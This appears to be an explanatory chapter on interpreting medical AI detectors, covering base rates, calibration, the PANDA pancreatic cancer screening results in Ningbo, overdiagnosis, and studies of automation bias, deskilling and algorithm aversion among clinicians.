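If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless scan, a scan is worth doing only when the odds exceed 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. In the group with a base rate of 1%, an alarm raises the probability to well above that threshold, so the patient should have the scan. In the group with a base rate of 0.1%, an alarm raises it only to 0.6%, so the alarm shouldn't change what the doctor does. At this threshold, the detector's alarms are useful only where the base rate is at least about 0.33%. Where the base rate is above 2%, everyone should have the scan anyway, and the detector can help only by sparing some of them. For example, an all-clear would reduce a risk of 5% to 1.6%, which is below the threshold.

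The ratio of 50 is a value judgement, and any cut-off for further tests implies a similar judgement. In *Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data for early detection*, Wu, Luong and colleagues (2026) invited people aged 50–84 to have imaging and a blood test if their risk of pancreatic cancer over the next 18 months, estimated from their health records, was 1% or more. By the rule above, that cut-off is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless round of tests. Only 102 of the 1,251 eligible people enrolled. Some of the others may have weighed the harms differently, though people also have many other reasons for not joining a study.

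Surgery needs a higher threshold than a scan because a needless operation does far more harm. Removing part of the pancreas can leave a healthy person with diabetes, and some patients die of the operation. If needless surgery is a quarter as bad as leaving a cancer in place, the odds of cancer must exceed 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, to justify operating. The 5.8% probability that justified a scan is well below that.

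Suppose the scan finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of people without cancer. It would then flag about 66 of the 73 people with true alarms and 59 of the 1,188 with false ones, so the probability of cancer would rise from about 6% after the first alarm to about 53% after both. This calculation assumes that the scan's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If an inflamed pancreas can set off both, the probability after two alarms would be lower.

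### When a score is a probability

To apply the threshold to one patient, a doctor needs that patient's probability of disease. A detector's score can serve as that probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients who score 20% have the disease. EchoNext-Mini's scores for a narrowed aortic valve, for example, were far too high. Khan and colleagues found that studies of AI for pancreatic cancer almost always report AUC but rarely report calibration.

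A change in the base rate is enough to make a detector's scores miscalibrated. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of cancer patients and healthy people, and a certain texture is four times as common in the patients. In the training data, four in five people with that texture have cancer, so the detector learns to score them at 80%. At a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, the texture raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%, but the detector will still report 80%. Its AUC will not reveal the problem, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, and the ranking is still right.

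If the developers know both base rates, they can correct the score. They convert it to odds, divide by the odds of disease in the training data, and multiply by the odds at the clinic. Here that turns 4 to 1 into 4 to 99. The correction works only if cancers and healthy organs look the same in the training data and at the clinic. If the clinic's patients have smaller tumours or more inflammation, the hospital has to compare scores with outcomes among its own patients and adjust the scores to match.

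Detectors that use health records instead of images face the same low base rates. Makiev, Samoylenko and colleagues (2026) reviewed such detectors for pancreatic cancer in *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* and concluded that they show promise. According to Khan and colleagues, the detectors had a pooled AUC of 0.785, but fewer than 1% of their alarms would be true in the general population.

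### PANDA before Ningbo

PANDA, a detector developed by Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, best shows what happens when a hospital acts on such alarms. It searches for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where radiologists can rarely see early ones. Doctors could not mark tumours on these scans for training, so they outlined them on contrast scans of the same patients, and software transferred the outlines to the scans without contrast.

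According to 陈 (2026), in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, the developers aimed for a specificity of 99.9% because only about one person in 10,000 has the disease. A specificity of 99% would mean about 100 false alarms for each cancer.

In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported that the AI tool PANDA, run on existing scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, had a sensitivity of 92.9% for pancreatic lesions of all kinds and a specificity of 99.9%. But the 99.9% comes from an upgraded version tested on only 4,110 of these patients, and the figure excludes alarms caused by certain other diseases in or near the pancreas. The original version, tested on the other 16,420, had a specificity of 99.0%, or about ten false alarms per 1,000 people without a lesion.

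When the original version reported the most common form of pancreatic cancer, it was right 56% of the time. That figure is high largely because 44 of the 16,420 patients had the cancer, about 20 times the rate among adults in general. Cao and colleagues forecast that screening the general public with the upgraded version would produce 11 true alarms and 100 false ones per 100,000 scans, so about 10% of alarms would be true. They compare this favourably with the 4.4% they cite for mammography.

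### What happened in Ningbo

In November 2024 the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began running PANDA on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Wang's New York Times report, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, gives the results up to about the start of 2026.

| | Number | Share with pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
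| Scans | about 180,000 | 0.013% |
| Alarms | about 1,400 | 1.7% |
| Patients judged to need further tests | about 300 | 8% |
| Cancers found | about 24, of which 14 early | |

For 180,000 scans, the 2023 forecast implies about 20 true alarms and 180 false ones. The hospital found slightly more than 20 cancers, but about 1,376 alarms did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, more than seven times the forecast number of false alarms.

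Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI tool used to detect pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans*, counts only the 1,100 alarms that doctors dismissed, or 6.1 per 1,000 scans, and contrasts this with one per 1,000 in the 2023 study. The rates differ partly because the 2023 figure leaves out alarms caused by other pancreatic disease. Zhu Kelei, head of the hospital's pancreatic department, says PANDA sometimes flags pancreatitis, an inflammation of the organ. The original version's rate of ten per 1,000 may be a fairer comparison, and by that standard Ningbo did no worse than the study.

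If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as doing a needless scan, the average Ningbo alarm, with a 1.7% chance of cancer, falls just short of justifying a new scan. But Zhu's team first takes a second look at the existing scan, which is much cheaper, and calls patients in only if the team still thinks they need more tests. Among the patients called in, the chance of cancer was about 8%, well above the threshold for a new scan.

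These figures can't be used to calculate PANDA's sensitivity, because they don't include how many cancers later appeared among the 178,600 scans that set off no alarm. They also don't show whether any of the 1,100 dismissed alarms were right.

### Newer results

*AI医生的“全科时代”来了 达摩院通用医疗影像模型登上国际顶级学术期刊 一次CT可识别超过146种病症* (夏, 2026) gives a later count from Ningbo. By early August 2026, PANDA had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, and 38 patients had had surgery intended to cure them. The article doesn't give the number of alarms, so the predictive value is unknown. The count is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one, because it implies about 60 cancers in the latest 60,000 scans, after about 24 in the first 180,000. The hospital has opened an early-detection clinic for pancreatic cancer, which may have attracted higher-risk patients, or the two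 counts may include different kinds of case.

Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, uses a related system that checks each CT scan for several diseases. It has processed 145,900 scans since May 2026 and raised about 3,400 high-risk and 10,500 medium-risk alerts, according to *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查 余杭“平扫CT+AI一扫多筛”项目入选首批国家标志性重大应用场景项目* (王, 吴 and 张, 2026). Doctors have confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses. That is 0.9% of all the alerts, or 3.8% of the high-risk ones if every confirmed case came from that group. Some patients may still be awaiting tests. Nearly one scan in ten set off an alert, far more than in Ningbo, which is expected because each added disease brings its own false alarms.

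夏 also reports a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 57% of the pancreatic cancers in the screened group were early-stage. One year after diagnosis, 90% of the screened patients were alive, compared with 49% of a control group. The article doesn't give the number of patients or explain how the researchers chose the controls.

Survival figures like these can mislead even in a careful study, because they measure time from diagnosis. Suppose a tumour will kill a man in December whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in June, he survives for six months. If a detector had found the tumour a year earlier, he would have survived for 18 months and counted as a one-year survivor, but he would still have died on the same day. Researchers call this lead-time bias. Earlier detection may well have saved some of the Shanghai patients, but we could only learn how many by comparing deaths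 among everyone screened with deaths among everyone not screened.

Two prospective studies of PANDA-type screening are under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT* describes one with an estimated 5,000 participants, in which two radiologists review each alarm before the patient is recalled. It will report how many people are recalled and what share of alarms are true. At the general adult rate of 13 cases per 100,000, 5,000 people would include fewer than one with the most common form of the cancer, so the study will have to rely on higher-risk patients or on precursor lesions, which it also counts. The other study, listed in *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer*, plans to include 400,000 people aged 50 and over, which would mean about 50 cancers even at the general adult rate.

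### The dispute over false alarms and overdiagnosis

Zhu said of the Ningbo patients whose cancers PANDA helped to find, "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives." Several of their scans had raised no concern before the alarm. Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who works on REDMOD, told the New York Times that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have been terrified, called back and put through invasive tests, only to learn they were healthy.

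The numbers support part of each view. Cao and colleagues found that radiologists could easily rule out 70 of 76 false alarms in their first group of patients. In Ningbo, doctors dismissed 1,100 of the alarms after reviewing the scans, so most people with a false alarm probably never heard about it. That left about 276 people who doctors thought needed more tests but who did not turn out to have pancreatic cancer. Goenka's "hundreds" is about right if the hospital reached all these people, but Zhu says it lacks the staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up. False alarms can therefore also harm people with cancer by delaying the hospital's calls to them.

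Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least in China. Cao and colleagues estimated that if 10% of alarms are true, finding one cancer would require follow-up tests for ten people, which would cost about $1,264–1,685 in Shanghai. At Ningbo's 8%, it would cost about a quarter more. The estimate doesn't include anxiety or complications.

Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, doubts that PANDA adds much for experienced specialists. She told the Times that some of the tumours in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists, but accepted that the tool could be a valuable backstop where specialists are scarce. In that study, PANDA outperformed all 33 radiologists who read the scans without contrast dye, including pancreatic specialists. Radiologists who did not specialise in the pancreas gained most from its help, which fits her view.

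Overdiagnosis is a separate problem from false alarms. It means finding a real disease that would never have troubled the patient. A biopsy confirms the disease, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in every figure given so far, including the predictive value.

Even in one of PANDA's best-known successes, it is hard to tell whether the alarm saved the patient's life. A 75-year-old woman in Shanghai had a CT scan to check her lungs. According to 陈, the scan did not show the tumour, but PANDA detected a widened pancreatic duct and estimated a 75% risk of a pancreatic lesion. A contrast scan revealed a 1.8-centimetre mass, surgeons removed it, and the pathologist found one millimetre of invasive cancer. 陈 presents her as a patient whose life the AI saved. That may be right, since pancreatic cancer is usually deadly once it spreads, but nobody can know how fast the cancer would have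 grown or whether she would have died of something else first.

The risk of overdiagnosis is probably greater for the milder conditions that PANDA also finds. Of the 26 lesions that doctors initially missed in the first group of the 2023 study, 13 were cysts or a usually benign type of cystic tumour, and only one was the most common form of pancreatic cancer. The patient whose story opens the Times report had a neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and less aggressive cancer.

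Overdiagnosis raises the threshold for acting because it makes the average miss less harmful. If a third of the cancers that follow-up scans reveal would never have caused harm, a miss that seemed 50 times as bad as a needless scan would be only about 33 times as bad on average, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 2.9%. Cancers that doctors find too late to treat have the same effect, and about ten of the first 24 cancers in Ningbo were not early.

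To measure overdiagnosis, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have their scans checked by the detector or not, and follow both groups for years. Without overdiagnosis, the unscreened group should eventually catch up in the number of cancers diagnosed. If it never did, the remaining difference would be an estimate of the cancers that need not have been found. The 400,000-person study is observational, so it provides counts of alarms and cancers but not this comparison.

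## What happens when experts trust a detector that is wrong?

The rule for acting on an alarm works only if the doctor gives the alarm the weight its predictive value justifies. People often give a machine's output too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea to aviation research. Experimenters have since measured this bias in radiologists, radiographers and other clinicians.

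### Two errors and their causes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the expert acts on a false alarm, for example by calling a healthy woman back because the detector marked a harmless spot on her mammogram. In an error of omission, the expert misses a cancer because the detector did not mark it. A hospital usually learns of an error of commission, because the follow-up test finds nothing, but may not learn of an error of omission until the cancer causes symptoms.

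The simplest explanation for both is saved effort. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They averaged 179 seconds per scan without a commercial detector and 136 seconds with it. Radiologists remarked that having the tool encouraged complacency, though faster reading isn't necessarily careless.

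People may also believe that the machine is better than they are. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the makers of a commercial product had tuned it for high sensitivity, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed a rating cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI, while those who changed only their confidence mostly cited trust.

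Doctors also defer to wrong advice from each other, so belief in the machine's superiority can't fully explain why they defer to a wrong AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally with either label.

Shared responsibility may also play a part, since someone who thinks a case is getting a second check may feel less accountable for the result. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. But accountability can also push people to act on an alarm they doubt. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up such an alarm because of the possible legal consequences.

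Time pressure is a plausible cause but less well tested. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that British readers typically took 25 seconds over a mammogram with no AI prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. A reader with many mammograms to read has a reason to skip the extra checking, but the study did not vary how much time readers had.

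People also seem to defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. If so, automation bias should be especially strong when a detector flags signs that no person can see.

### An experiment with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing is abnormal and 5 means cancer is very likely. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

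| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, although the inexperienced group averaged only five months' practice with mammograms and the very experienced group more than 15 years. The difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that checked its staff only on cases the machine got right would therefore not learn who could catch the machine's mistakes.

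Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more needless tests. The researchers measured how far such suggestions shifted the ratings, and inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, but not how much harm it does in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The error rate alone makes a large difference. With 30% of suggestions wrong, an inexperienced radiologist in this experiment would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologist responded to each error in the same way, the figure would be about 77%.

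Radiologists would probably also respond differently to each error outside the experiment. They may become wary if they see a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case, but may stop checking if they see one in a hundred. Real consequences for patients might make them more careful. Their true susceptibility could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment.

The results also lack a comparison with unaided reading. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate 55% of the mammograms correctly, for example, then right suggestions would have added about 25 percentage points and wrong ones subtracted about 35, so the 60-point gap would overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The study also counted a radiologist as wrong for rating a harmless finding 3 instead of 2, even though the radiologist had missed no cancer.

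### False alarms from real software

Kim and colleagues tested a real detector. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with the detector and once without, at least four weeks apart. The detector raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

The detector's false alarms affected the three inexperienced readers most. At the places it wrongly flagged, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the detector, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the detector and 21 times with it. The moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 readings without it and 14 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the detector.

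The detector also helped the inexperienced readers, who were the most easily misled. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but there were so few scans that this could be due to chance. We can't learn much from the study about errors of omission, because the researchers selected scans for true and false alarms, not for aneurysms that the detector had missed. In all but one case, the reference standard was only the agreement of two senior specialists.

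In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect than Dratsch did. They recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays. Each participant was due to judge three sets of arm or hand X-rays, first without AI, then with an AI's heat map, and then with its verdict. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 sets in the study.

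| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the AI got right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Sets the AI got wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Correct verdicts from the AI raised participants' accuracy by about 13 points. Wrong ones lowered it by about 5 points overall, with a drop of about 10 among students and about 4 among qualified radiographers. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. They also seem to have noticed that the AI was poor. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

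These figures don't reflect hospital practice any better than Dratsch's do. Only 3% of the participants used a proper diagnostic display, and 43% used a phone. Their overall accuracy before seeing the AI's output was 52%, little better than guessing, which left limited room for wrong advice to lower it.

### When the detector stays silent

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on errors of omission. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without assistance and again six weeks later with a commercial detector. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the detector missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised false alarms.

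| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the cancers the detector missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the healthy women it flagged | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader went from finding about ten of the 14 cancers the detector missed to finding five or six. More surprisingly, readers made fewer mistakes about the healthy women when the detector wrongly flagged them.

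Weak alarms may have reassured the readers. The detector displayed a prompt for any score of 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose images had three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her images without the detector, but only two did with it. They may have taken the low scores to mean that the spots were probably harmless. That would explain both results in the table, because the detector would have made readers less willing to recall anyone without a strong alarm. Some of the change could also come from repetition, because readers always used the detector in the second session.

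The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the detector, compared with 0.47 without it. This 6% fall seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone, although Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that it explains the additional misses. They may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them, as radiologists often did with lung nodules in Kundel and Nodine's experiments.

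*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, supports the idea that a detector changes how suspicious a reader must be before acting. It used 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each mammogram twice and discussing the suspicious ones. With a detector's help, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. They also correctly cleared 326 of the 379 healthy women, up from 255, and read 38% faster.

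After seeing the detector's output, the individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. The readers deferred to the detector most often when they had seen only subtle signs, and hardly ever when they had seen strong ones. The benefit to healthy women would probably be smaller in ordinary screening, because the radiologists in the study recalled a third of the healthy women when working alone, while the original screening had recalled only 2% of them.

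Looking where a detector points can still improve results overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The same habit leads to an error of omission when the cancer is in an area the detector did not mark. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, according to Sánchez. Any extra omissions were evidently fewer than the extra cancers found.

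### Wrong advice from language models

Experiments with language models suggest that the problem extends beyond images. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The course didn't fully protect them, but it may have helped. The trial couldn't show whether it did, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

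Written advice may be harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can inspect the marked spot, but Sánchez suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. The trial did not test this hypothesis.

These experiments also need to separate the effect of advice from ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk and counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

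### Does the skill fade?

Relying on a detector may also make people worse at working without one. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A detector can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

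*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced a detector at the end of 2021. During a separate trial, the detector was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector's introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

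Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected the doctors were relying too much on the AI. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have lost a skill within three months. They may instead have become less vigilant. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen may search less carefully on days without them.

The study was observational, however, and the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether doctors hurried because they had no data on how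 long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, of about 12 points. If its first three months were unusually good by chance, its rate would have tended to fall afterwards with or without AI.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the detector arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less vigilant, with the detector making up for about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour lost vigilance as the explanation, and suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already dropped.

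Any additional growths the doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare reliably.

A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detector. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

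| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the detector was removed, experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76–1.12). The Polish study's figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

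The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might appear while doctors use the detector and fade after they stop. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so they could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. The detector did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results either, which may mean they never relied on it much.

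Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not decline after a detector was introduced. But doctors' growing experience over three years could hide a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

### Skills that nobody had

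If a detector breaks down after experts have come to rely on it, their lost skill matters only for the things they could once find themselves. Suppose that 80 of every 100 cancers have visible signs and 20 have signs that no person can see. A radiologist working alone finds 60 of the 80. If the hospital uses a detector for some years and it then breaks down, a radiologist whose skill has faded might find only 50, which is worse than before the hospital bought the detector. The radiologist would miss the other 20 cancers, just as radiologists did before the hospital had the detector.

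A radiologist who keeps the skill can also catch some of the detector's mistakes about visible cancers. If the skill fades, the hospital loses that check, perhaps without noticing. Radiologists could never provide this check for hidden cancers.

The line between visible and hidden signs is often unclear. In the REDMOD study, radiologists flagged nearly two in five of the pancreatic cancers that had originally passed as normal. If radiologists left such cancers to the detector, they might stop looking for the faint signs they can see. They might also put too much trust in an all-clear from a detector known for finding hidden cancers, and dismiss a visible lump because the detector had not flagged it.

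Trainees who always work with a detector may never acquire the visible part of the skill. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the detector, but after it was removed, their adjusted results were about the same as before they used it. The detector had not measurably harmed their skill, but it had not taught them to find more polyps on their own either. By contrast, the ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's had been taught which features to look for.

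## Why do experts discount a detector that is right?

In the mammography experiment, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. People also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine more accurate than they are. One well-studied form of this is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even after it has outperformed a person.

### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the effect and tested one cause of it in five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each past student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the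 results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Even those who had watched the model beat the human forecaster were less likely to choose it, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's errors, which were usually larger, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

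*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) came to the opposite conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Both conclusions can be right if people favour an algorithm until they see it err. The confidence ratings in the first admissions study fit this explanation. People who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.7. Those who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at only 2.5.

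When a detector looks for a rare disease, most of its alarms can be false even if each one is worth a further scan, so anyone who uses it will often see it be wrong. A doctor who judged the detector by how often its alarms were false might well stop ordering the scans.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors, though they may have differed in other ways too.

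Participants in the 2015 studies were not experts, and they had to choose the model or the human outright. A radiologist can instead give a detector's output more or less weight in each case.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured that weight in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

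The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding, without access to the clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients. They then gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays of different patients in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers could use the last two groups to compare one radiologist's opinions of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

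Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdicts. The radiologists did respond to the AI's predictions. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and they spent slightly longer on each patient.

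Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own also did better with the AI, but those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse.

### Two errors in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model based on Bayes' rule, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the model can give each piece of evidence its own weight:

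log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The radiologist's own odds already include the base rate. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that b, the weight on the AI, was 0.26 and d, the weight on the radiologist's own reading, was 0.88. They use the term automation neglect for giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own reading, so that b is smaller than d. Because a weight on a logarithm acts as a power, an AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only 4^0.26, or about 1.4.

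Radiologists' other error is to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own. Both readings come from the same X-ray, so the same shadow may have raised both. A version of the model in which radiologists ignored this overlap fitted their answers much better than versions in which they allowed for it.

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading multiplies the odds by 4, and so does the AI's.

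| How the AI's reading counts | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (radiologist alone) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Independent, with full weight | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Fully redundant, so it adds nothing | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Independent, but with half weight | 8 to 9 | 47% |

Half weight multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4. A radiologist with the weights estimated in the experiment would arrive at about 41%, which is far too low if the readings are independent and too high if they are redundant. The same habit can therefore lead a radiologist to trust the AI too little on one X-ray and too much on another.

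### Why only ignoring the overlap does harm

Of these two errors, only ignoring the overlap can leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI. Suppose the radiologist orders another test whenever the probability is above 40%. Without the AI, the probability is 31%, so the radiologist doesn't order the test. If the AI's reading is independent and the radiologist gives it half weight, the probability rises to 47% and the radiologist orders the test, which is also the right decision at the correct probability of 64%. If the threshold were 50%, the radiologist would wrongly skip the test, but would have skipped it without the AI too.

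Automation neglect alone always leaves the radiologist's probability between their initial estimate and the correct probability. The radiologist may lose some of the benefit of good advice, but will not cross a threshold because of it unless the correct probability also does. The advice will still be wrong for some patients, but on average it can only help.

If the readings are redundant, the correct probability is still 31%. A radiologist who treats them as independent gets 64% and orders a needless test that they would not have ordered without the AI. Giving the AI too much weight can cause similar harm, because it also moves the probability too far.

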